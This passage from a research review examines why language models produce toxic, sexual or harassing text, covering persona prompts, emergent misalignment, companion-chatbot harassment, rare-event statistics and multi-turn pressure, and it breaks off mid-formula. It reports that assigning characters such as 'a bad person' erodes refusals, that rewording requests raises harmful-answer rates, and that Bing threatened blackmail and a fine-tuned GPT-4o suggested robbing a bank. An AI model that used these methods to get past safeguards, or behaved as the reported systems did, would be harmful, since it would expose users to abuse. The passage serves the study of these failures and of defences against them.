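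The new method also held up best under further training in most settings, but supervised fine-tuning lasted longer for a smaller model after a lot of retraining on cheating examples. The experiments covered cheating and harmful advice, so the results may not apply to sexual or harassing text. But practice at recovering from a bad start addresses a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, which mostly changes how answers begin.

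Intervening during pretraining may have more lasting effects. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that further training can quickly reverse unlearning done after pretraining. They instead filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also trained the model to predict such text badly. Restoring a one-billion-weight model's normal performance on medical papers then took over 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone. As with filtering, though, the method may work less well on abuse than on a specialist field such as medicine.

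*IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies a similar idea to toxicity by penalising a model for assigning high probability to toxic tokens in its training text. In the labelling experiment by Korbak and colleagues, intervening early also worked better than fine-tuning an ordinary model afterwards.

### Whether a model needs to know about abuse

Removing all knowledge of abuse could backfire, because a model has to recognise abuse to refuse it, or to advise someone who shows it a threatening message. Goyal and colleagues argue that developers should suppress toxic output without erasing a model's knowledge of toxic language. Rafailov and colleagues draw a similar distinction for coding assistants, which should understand common programming mistakes so that they can correct them, but should not make those mistakes themselves.

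The pretraining experiments partly support this argument. Models that had seen little hostile text were worse at detecting it and, in one study, slightly worse at refusing harmful requests. But the experiments do not show what happens when a developer removes only the ability to write abuse and keeps the ability to recognise it. The unlearning results do not show this either, because Atil and colleagues used MMLU to check what their models retained, and MMLU does not test whether a model can identify an insult.

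A developer could also use a separate guard model to recognize such text, which weakens the case for keeping this knowledge in the model that writes the replies. The case for keeping it is stronger for harassment than for profanity, because a model often needs to understand the situation to recognize that a polite message is degrading. That understanding is also much of what a model needs to write such a message, so it could still write one even if a developer removed every component that promotes swearwords and slurs.

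## How an assigned character or tone changes the output

An instruction that doesn't mention abuse can still make a chatbot more abusive. When researchers told ChatGPT in 2023 to write as "a bad person", it went from declining most requests for toxic statements to answering almost all of them. The usual explanation is that a model writes as whichever speaker best fits its context. Its training text includes many speakers, some of them crude or cruel, and describing the speaker changes which ones the model imitates.

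### A speaker inferred from the context

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) sets out this view for base models. A developer can turn a base model into a simple chatbot by starting the context with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then what such an assistant would write next. But the training text also includes novels, screenplays and interviews, so a conversation can lead the model to play other characters, such as the rejected lover, a stock figure in fiction. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had declared its love for them or threatened them with blackmail.

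A context leaves many possible characters open, and each new sentence makes some of them more likely, so the model is not fixed to one from the start. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, because no object was fixed in advance.

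This can be written as a weighted average over characters:

p(reply | context) = Σ_c p(character c | context) · p(reply | character c, context)

In an invented example, there are only two kinds of speaker. Courteous speakers write a hostile reply 1% of the time and crude speakers 40% of the time. If the context gives crude speakers a weight of 2%, the chance of a hostile reply is about 1.8%. An operator then adds "edgy" to the system prompt, a word 20 times as common in text about crude speakers as in text about courteous ones. The weight of crude speakers rises from 2% to 29%, and the chance of a hostile reply rises to about 12%, although the operator never mentioned insults.

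Telling a model to be "blunt" could have a similar effect, and telling it to be "flirtatious" would make it more likely to write like the speakers in romance novels, dating chats and pornography. Operators give instructions about tone, as xAI did for Grok in July 2025. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the default speaker, but the model can still write as the others.

Shanahan and colleagues also argue that abusive output shows that a model learned to imitate abusive people, as it learned to imitate polite ones, and doesn't reveal the model's true personality. They use role-play to describe a model's behaviour and leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to a character.

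### ChatGPT with 90 characters

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested how assigned characters affected the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They used the system prompt to give it one of 90 characters, including politicians, dictators, athletes, people with common names and simple types such as "a good person". They asked for statements about more than 120 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions, and generated five responses for each combination. In a separate test, they had ChatGPT, as each character, continue 2,000 of the sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had collected.

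| Character | Toxicity of statements | Requests for toxic text answered | Toxicity of continued sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 92% | 0.53 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |

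Assigning a character changes a model's refusals as strikingly as it changes the toxicity of its output. A helpful assistant would refuse politely, but a nasty person is unlikely to. Assigning a character can therefore weaken a safeguard even if the user never argues against it.

The toxicity scores for the statements overstate what a user would typically see, because Deshpande and colleagues recorded the highest score among five responses and most of these results come from requests for negative statements. The continued sentences give a fairer comparison because the model had only one attempt at each. On these, toxicity was still more than four times as high with "a bad person" as with no character, but less than twice as high with dictators. A notorious name therefore affected the model's statements about countries and religions much more than its continuation of an ordinary sentence.

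Even when users asked the model only to say something about a subject, without requesting anything unpleasant, more than 8% of the responses scored above 0.5.

Toxicity also depended on the target. Averaged over all characters, it was 0.33 for statements about sexual orientations and 0.22 for statements about races. Among races, it ranged from 0.10 for Africans to 0.29 for Northern Europeans. Statements about men were more toxic than statements about women. Both patterns reverse what is usual in online abuse. Deshpande and colleagues suggest that the human feedback used in post-training covered abuse of some groups better than others. They did not test this, but it would fit the reward formula, in which training suppresses a kind of text only as far as the reward model penalises it.

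The researchers also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each character was to be "bad". Its answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the toxicity of ChatGPT's output. This supports the role-play account, since a model trained on text that describes a historical figure as cruel should write more cruelly as that figure.

### Newer models

ChatGPT has changed a great deal since March 2023, so these figures are out of date. The closest replication, *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), tested Qwen-Turbo, Ernie-4.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. The researchers translated the characters into Chinese, left out some they considered unsuitable for China, and asked the models for statements about 240 social groups, which produced about 1.48 million texts. For each combination, they used the highest toxicity score among up to three responses, ignoring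 refusals.

They then compared each score with the same model's score when it had no character. When Qwen was asked for toxic statements, playing "a hateful person" raised its toxicity score about ninefold. In DeepSeek, "a nasty person" raised the score more than tenfold, even with milder requests. Hunyuan's ratios mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3. One of Ernie's exceeded 40, but Ernie's scores without a character were close to zero, so a rise from 0.005 to 0.2 would produce a ratio that large. The average increases are more informative than the ratios. Simple descriptions, most of them negative, raised toxicity scores by about 0.21 in Ernie, 0.145 in Qwen and 0.075 in Hunyuan.

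The effect on refusals was less consistent than in ChatGPT. Most characters made Qwen and Ernie refuse less often, but the simple descriptions made DeepSeek refuse more often, while the answers it did give became more toxic. Assigning the character "a good person" left toxicity almost unchanged in all four models, so the effect on toxicity comes from the kind of character, not from role-play itself.

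These results depend on Perspective's scores for Chinese text, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may miss cultural nuances. The large differences between models are still useful evidence that developers can limit the effect.

Liu and colleagues also tried a protection that doesn't change the model's weights. A second model reviewed Qwen's drafts and suggested changes for up to three rounds. On the 1,000 requests that had produced the most toxic responses, typical toxicity scores fell from 0.6–0.8 to 0.1–0.3. Scores would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked the worst responses and a new response to the same request would usually score lower.

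Two papers also link role-play to unsafe output more broadly. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.3% with no character to 17.3% with a character in the system prompt. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites research in which extra training for role-play made models better at playing characters but less safe with some characters and scenarios.

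Researchers can also set a tone by steering a model's activations. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares stories that a model wrote from the same opening. An angry version about a hated teacher scored 0.91 for toxicity, and the unsteered version scored 0.41. A joyful version scored only 0.39, although its narrator laughs and dances when told that a teacher has been rushed to hospital. These are single examples, but the joyful story illustrates how a toxicity score can miss cruelty because the tone is cheerful.

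### How bad advice brings out a bad character

Fine-tuning can change a model's default character even when no instruction mentions one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers, each in a single field such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

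The weighted average over characters may explain this. A competent assistant rarely gives bad car advice, while a careless or malicious speaker often does. Training on bad car advice can lower the penalty on every example at once by giving such speakers more weight. But these speakers also give bad advice about money and health, so the model's answers on those subjects get worse too. Wang and colleagues propose essentially this explanation.

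They looked for evidence of it in GPT-4o's activations, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features trained on some of the model's pretraining data. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then steered the model with each one. The ten features with the strongest effect made the original GPT-4o give malicious or unethical answers when added, and made the fine-tuned copies behave better when subtracted.

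The researchers named the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. In WebText, GPT-2's training data, the passages that activated it most were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In a collection of chatbot conversations, it was also very active on prompts in which users assigned the model a character to try to bypass its safeguards. Instructions and fine-tuning may therefore affect some of the same internal mechanisms. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm or to conflict in fiction.

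A change in persona can be easier to see in models trained to reason in writing before they answer. After OpenAI rewarded a version of its o3-mini model for bad answers, some of its reasoning referred to a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona instead of to ChatGPT.

The passages from WebText show what the feature responds to, but not which documents GPT-4o learned it from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) came closer to identifying such documents by using four open models and a million web documents from an open pretraining collection. The documents most closely linked to the harmful features repeatedly described villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Steering a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had previously behaved well. This is the best evidence so far that stories on the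 web can lead to bad behaviour in a model, though only retraining without those stories could show that they are necessary.

Most earlier studies found the relevant directions in models that were already misaligned, so fine-tuning might have created them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compared them with random directions, which makes it more likely that the characters existed before that fine-tuning.

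Small amounts of training data can cause misalignment or reverse it. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect health advice in the training data, 25% incorrect answers were enough to cause some misalignment, and the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%. They also trained a copy of GPT-4o on insecure code, then almost eliminated the resulting misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. A developer could therefore monitor the feature for early warning, and a model misaligned in this way may be fairly easy to repair.

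### Doubts about the explanation

Emergent misalignment may not always require a bad character. *Position* (2026), a critique of this field, reports on models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. On questions from the original research, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological preferences. Both rates are close to the 4.0% that another team had reported for malicious code. Some of what researchers attribute to toxic characters could therefore be a general effect of training a model on something odd.

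*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. It proposes an experiment combining harmful fine-tuning with training that preserves this ability. If the assistant still became more malicious, the damage could not fully explain the change.

Reported rates also depend on the data, the model, the training method, the judge and the scoring thresholds, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and a model that has simply become less capable can look malicious. The steering results are stronger evidence, because adding and subtracting the same feature had opposite effects. We can be fairly confident that features linked to toxic characters influence behaviour, but less confident that they account for every case.

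None of this work directly tests sexual text. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions about subjects such as health, dangerous activities and power, and defined misalignment as malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A model could become much more willing to write love scenes without its misalignment score changing. The scatological data in *Position* come closest to testing crude material, and they produced no more misalignment than the aesthetic preferences did.

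### Adult modes and companion chatbots

A chatbot's operator partly decides whether it writes sexual fiction for adults. The same model could write a love scene on an adult service and decline to write one on a homework service, since the context and the reward can differ. Demand is apparently high. Bell (2026), in *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*, cites a report that sexual and other "NSFW" (not safe for work) uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. These uses can include images as well as text, so the figure does not measure how much erotica Grok writes or how much of it concerns real people.

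Companion chatbots offer some evidence on what happens when sexual conversation is part of the product. Luka presents its chatbot Replika as a caring friend. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English reviews of the app from the US Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, then used software to select 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human reviewers confirmed 800.

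In 177 of the 800 complaints, users described advances that continued after they had objected. Another 106 complained of unwanted sexual photos or requests for photos, and 93 described sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. In 21 cases the reviewers said they were minors. These messages are harassing because the user is their target, even if the same words would be welcome in a sexual conversation the user had agreed to.

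The timing of complaints suggests that product decisions mattered. Complaints rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's characters began sending selfies, including erotic ones. Complaints peaked at almost 3% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when Luka extended the erotic selfies to male characters. After Italy's data protection authority intervened in early 2023, the company restricted erotic role-play and complaints fell.

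Still, Luka changed several things at once. The selfies were also a way to sell subscriptions, so some of the advances may have come from sales prompts rather than from anything the model had learned. If users angry about losing erotic role-play also posted reviews, those reviews alone would have lowered the share about harassment. People with complaints are also more likely to write reviews, so the data do not measure how many users received unwanted advances.

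Feedback from users is another possible cause. Luka's chief executive said in 2021 that Replika used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on such feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research finding that most Replika users were young men, and warn that a chatbot trained on one group's preferences may suit others badly. If enough users reward flirting, training will make the model more likely to flirt with someone who wanted a friend, unless it has learned to tell the two situations apart.

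### Does permission lead to harassment?

There is a good case for allowing adult fiction, since it need not harm anyone and attempts to block sexual text tend to block other text too, as C4's word list did. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a similar problem in Replika, which used simple keyword detection to reserve sexual subjects for paying customers. One user could not mention a personal problem because it was somewhat sexual.

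The case against sexual role-play concerns the setting more than the fiction, since operators often cannot check who is asking or who the text is about. A company that charges for sexual conversation also has a reason to steer users towards it, including lonely people who came for support and may tolerate the chatbot's advances to keep that support.

No study described here has tested whether permitting consensual sexual text makes a model more likely to write harassing text. It might, because pornographic and hostile text overlap on the web, so a context that favours one may also favour the other. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models produce different types of harmful response through the same mechanism. If erotica also relied on that mechanism, training a model to write erotica could weaken other safeguards. But a tender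 scene between two willing characters may have little in common with a threat, and a model might learn to treat them differently.

Permitting sexual fiction could also increase harassment without making the model more hostile. A rule against all sexual text also blocks sexual text about real people. Suppose that 1,000 users ask for such text. If a blanket refusal fails 1% of the time, 10 requests get through. If the operator permits fiction and relies on the model to notice real people, and the model misses them 10% of the time, 100 requests get through. The whole increase comes from requiring the model to judge who a text depicts and whether they agreed, which is harder than judging whether the text is sexual.

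An operator that allows adult fiction therefore needs separate protection for real people and for users who do not want sexual conversation. An app setting helps only if the model follows it. In 85 of the Replika complaints, users reported that safety measures had failed, and some had received sexual advances after choosing "friend" or "brother" as the relationship.

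## How many separate attempts make a rare output likely

A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 requests will still fail regularly on a service that handles millions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as pushing unwanted replies into the tails of a model's output distribution. Such replies are rare, but enough attempts will eventually produce one. When every request starts a new conversation, earlier attempts are not in the context, so the chance of getting at least one bad output depends only on the failure rate per request and the number of requests.

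### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of producing a bad output. A single attempt then produces nothing bad with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all produce nothing bad with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one bad output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for repeated attempts at one prompt. The table shows the results when p is 1 in 10,000.

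| Attempts | Chance of at least one bad output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The users of a large platform could easily make a request 30,000 times between them, though few people would do so alone. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a bad output, they would get three bad outputs on average (30,000 × 1/10,000).

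The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one attempt does not affect another, but neither is guaranteed. An operator may change the model or its system prompt between attempts, and a chatbot that stores a user's earlier conversations may add parts of them to the context. If the program always chooses the most likely token, it should give the same answer every time, so 30,000 attempts would be no more likely to produce the rare output than one attempt.

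### Working backwards from 25 attempts

GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 continuations for 47% of the non-toxic sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues tested. If all the openings were equally risky, the rate per attempt would be

p = 1 − (1 − 0.47)^(1/25) ≈ 0.025

or one continuation in 40.

The openings were not equally risky, so the true average must be higher than 2.5%. If half of them had a rate of 0.1% and the other half 9.4%, about 2.5% of the safer openings and 91.5% of the riskier ones would produce toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. That gives the same 47% overall, but the average rate would be 4.8%, almost double the estimate. The 47% figure doesn't reflect this difference because it counts an opening that produces toxic text ten times the same as one that produces it once.

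Differences between prompts also affect how quickly repeated attempts produce a bad output. If every prompt had a 50% chance of producing one on each attempt, only about one prompt in 1,000 would produce none after ten attempts. If the chances were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average would still be 50%, but one prompt in 11 would produce none. Schaeffer and colleagues show that a few very resistant prompts can dominate the average in this way, even though each prompt's chance of avoiding a bad output falls exponentially with repeated attempts.

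### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this with 313 harmful requests and five fairly small post-trained models. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers to each at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

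| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes could inflate these figures. If every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. The judge was probably more accurate than that, or it would have flagged answers for far more than 17.9% of the requests to Olmo. The large increases for the Llama models and Qwen are therefore likely to be mostly real, but the increases for Phi-4 and Olmo are less certain. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so none of these figures is a rate for sexual or harassing text.

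Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate very small probabilities with fewer samples. They steered a copy of each model to give harmful answers more often, then reduced the weight of each answer to correct for this. If the steered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

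The results depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the riskiest of the 25 versions. The lower estimate is too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples, but p measured for one wording is still clearly a poor guide to p for another.

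### Forecasting from a small test

If users make one attempt at each of n different requests, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When each request has only a small probability of producing the rare output, the chance of seeing it at least once depends almost entirely on the sum of those probabilities. A few unusually risky requests can account for most of that sum, and a small test may not include any of them.

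In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the highest probability, p, that any request in a much larger set would produce a rare output. They measured p for each request in a small test and took the ten highest values. They converted each value to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted it against the logarithm of the share of test requests with a p at least that high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points should fall roughly on a straight line, so they fitted a line and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

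In an invented example, the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent's size falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 at 10,000 requests and 1.8 at 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest request in 100,000 is therefore about 1 in 60, although no tested request came close to that.

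Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base models. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can compute without generating thousands of answers. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, and 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

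This method is useful for spotting a risk before it appears, but too imprecise to estimate how many bad outputs a platform will produce. The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests and contained the same kinds of request, whereas real users change their requests when they learn what works.

### Rates in real conversations

OpenAI tested a more direct method that covers sexual and harassing text in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations and cut each off after a user's message. A new model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real replies the same way. The table gives the number of bad replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, the latest model in their ChatGPT tests.

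| Category | Forecast | Measured after release | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |

The measured rates are about one reply in 1,600 for harassment and one in 900 for sexual content. A random sample of 4,700 replies has, by the formula, a 95% chance of containing at least one that the grader classed as harassment. OpenAI's category includes abuse of groups and does not require a real, identifiable target, so harassment of a real, identifiable person is presumably rarer. Many of the replies came from the middle of a conversation, so the rates may include the effects of conversational pressure.

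For harassment, the forecast was less accurate than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. Across all 20 kinds of bad behaviour tracked in GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than that assumption, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the GPT-5 models as a group. The largest errors were roughly ten times that size, and the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. Williams and colleagues finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

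### Filters and rate limits

An output filter is a separate program that checks a reply before the user sees it. Suppose that a model produces a bad output once in 1,000 attempts and the filter misses 5% of bad outputs. Bad outputs then reach users only once in 20,000 attempts, but over 20,000 attempts there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

That calculation assumes the filter is equally likely to miss any bad output. But a filter may catch nearly all threats with swearwords and miss nearly all polite humiliation. If polite humiliation makes up 5% of the bad outputs, the average miss rate is still about 5%. But for users who ask only for that kind of text, the filter blocks almost nothing, and about one attempt in 1,000 still succeeds.

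A second filter helps only if it catches bad outputs that the first one misses. If a model produces one bad output per 1,000 attempts, two independent filters that each miss 5% of bad outputs would together miss 0.25% of them, or one in 400,000 attempts. If both filters miss the same outputs, the combined miss rate stays at 5%. Gehman and colleagues found signs of such overlap in protections for GPT-2. For 327 of their prompts, every model in the study, including the versions with added protections, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

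Filters also block harmless replies. If the same filter wrongly blocked 1% of them, then in a million replies it would stop 950 of the 1,000 bad ones and almost 10,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked replies would be harmless. A stricter threshold would catch more abuse but block even more harmless text. Harmless text that is in African American English or mentions minorities would probably be blocked more often than other harmless text, because toxicity classifiers often misjudge it.

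Rate limits reduce the number of attempts, n, but leave the chance of a bad output on each attempt, p, unchanged. If one attempt in 20,000 lets a bad output through, a user limited to 50 attempts a day has a 0.25% chance of seeing one on any given day, and a 60% chance over a year of using all 50 attempts every day. The limit does little for the platform as a whole, because 400 such users make 20,000 attempts a day, which produce an average of one bad output.

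An operator can also limit the number of blocked outputs per user. A filter that catches 95% of bad outputs will usually block many before it misses one. If the operator suspends an account after five blocks, a user who keeps asking for abuse has a 23% chance of getting any through before the suspension. But with a 1% false alarm rate, an innocent user would also reach five blocks after about 500 replies on average, so the operator would need to review the blocked replies or stop counting old blocks. This protection also depends on the filter's misses being independent, since a user whose requests always evade the filter never triggers a block.

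### What a screenshot proves

People tend to share the strangest or worst replies they get, rather than the ordinary ones. A genuine screenshot proves that a model can produce a certain output in some context, but it is very weak evidence of how often that happens. If 20,000 people each make one request, and anyone who gets an abusive reply posts it, the chance of at least one post is about 63% when 1 in 20,000 replies is abusive and practically 100% when 1 in 20 is. A model that gives abusive replies 1,000 times as often is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to lead to a post. A screenshot can also leave out earlier messages or instructions that made the reply more likely.

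Researchers face the same problem when they search for failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability. For example, OpenAI reports results on a set of real prompts chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of those about harassment, about 330 times the rate in ordinary use.

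Such prompts help find weaknesses, but they can mislead even about whether a model is improving. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, unsafe answers on the sexual prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in ordinary use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues' simulation also wrongly predicted that the rate in ordinary use would fall.

A fair estimate of how often a chatbot writes abuse has to count harmless replies as well as abusive ones. Researchers should draw conversations at random from a defined group of users, apply one definition of abuse throughout, and state what they left out. They also need a large sample, because a chatbot that writes abuse in 3% of its replies would still produce none in 100 attempts about 5% of the time.

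The grader's accuracy matters just as much. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 2,000, a model that never wrote any abuse would have a measured rate of 50 per 100,000. People should therefore check a sample of the flagged replies, and a sample of the unflagged ones to find what the grader missed.

Williams and colleagues meet several of these conditions by using random samples, a fixed grader and a check after release. But they left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People may well prefer temporary chats for sexual requests, so the true rate across ChatGPT could be higher.

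Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outside researchers, who cannot see private conversations, could therefore use public ones to make a rough estimate, at least for ChatGPT. For other companies' chatbots, they would first need real rates to compare the estimate with.

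## How pressure builds up within one conversation

A chatbot that declines a request in a new conversation may agree to it twenty messages into an old one. Everything written so far stays in the context, and each message is evidence about the kind of conversation the model is continuing. In theory this evidence can add up quickly, and experiments on older models broadly support this. Newer models resist much better in their makers' tests, though many of those tests cover harms other than harassment.

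### Seven messages

Suppose a model has learned to expect two kinds of conversation, abusive and ordinary, and that one in a thousand is abusive. The odds that a new conversation is abusive are then 1 to 999. The user sends a mild taunt, which is three times as common in abusive conversations as in ordinary ones, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3. If each later message also multiplies the odds by 3, the odds after n messages are 3ⁿ to 999.

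| Messages | Odds of an abusive exchange | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 243 to 999 | 20% |
| 6 | 729 to 999 | 42% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 999 | 69% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 999 | 98% |

At the seventh message, the model becomes more likely than not to produce sexually explicit or harassing text, even though that message is no ruder than the first. A tester who stopped after three messages would see almost no effect.

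The chance of a hostile reply is lower than these probabilities, because many replies in an abusive exchange are mild. If 40% of replies in abusive exchanges and 1% of replies in ordinary ones are hostile, the chance of a hostile reply to the seventh message is about 28%.

The model's own replies also affect what it writes next, because they become part of the text it is continuing. After four messages, the chance of a hostile reply is only about 4%. But if the model writes one, that reply is 40 times as likely in an abusive exchange as in a non-abusive one, so the odds that the exchange is abusive rise from 81:999 to 3,240:999. The next reply then has a 31% chance of being hostile, even if the user adds nothing provocative. The hostile reply continues to make another more likely until the user starts a new conversation.

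A refusal lowers the odds that the exchange is abusive. If refusals are half as common in abusive exchanges as in ordinary ones, each refusal halves the odds, and the user needs sixteen messages instead of seven to push them past even. If refusals are a third as common, each one cancels the effect of one taunt, and the odds never build up.

### Learning from the context

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same reasoning to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its context without any change to its weights. In one example, a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word was "Polish", although the prompt didn't say that the task was about nationalities.

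Their explanation starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography usually remains a biography to the end, so a model that works out early what it is reading will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept, θ. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

p(output | context) = ∫ p(output | θ, context) · p(θ | context) dθ

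This is the weighted average over characters from the role-play account, with concepts in place of characters. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one, θ*, is roughly its starting weight multiplied by exp(n · r), where

r = (1/n) log [p(examples | θ) / p(examples | θ*)]

If the examples fit the right concept better, r is negative and the weight on the wrong concept falls exponentially. In the seven-message example, the weight on the conversation being ordinary falls by a factor of 3 with each message, so r is −log 3, or about −1.1.

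Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, but only under strict assumptions. Every training document has to come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and produces a token from each. The language model also has to match its training data exactly. Finally, each example has to reveal more about the concept than the prompt's odd format obscures. A bare list of people and nationalities, for example, looks unlike most web pages. This last assumption is doubtful for abusive chats, because few training documents consist of one person making the same demand ten times.

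Small networks trained on an artificial dataset that fitted the theory did learn from their context, and they became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. The concept structure in the training data was crucial. But accuracy also depended on the order of the examples, whereas a product of independent factors is the same in any order. Larger networks also did better, even when their pretraining loss was no lower, which the theory does not explain.

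*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, imitate a Bayesian predictor even on kinds of function that were missing from their training. Much of the early work used toy problems, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models and to activation steering, which changes a model's activations directly. On this view, a run of messages and activation steering both change how much weight the model gives to a concept.

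### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied this reasoning to bad behaviour. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. They then write the model's output distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component:

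P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

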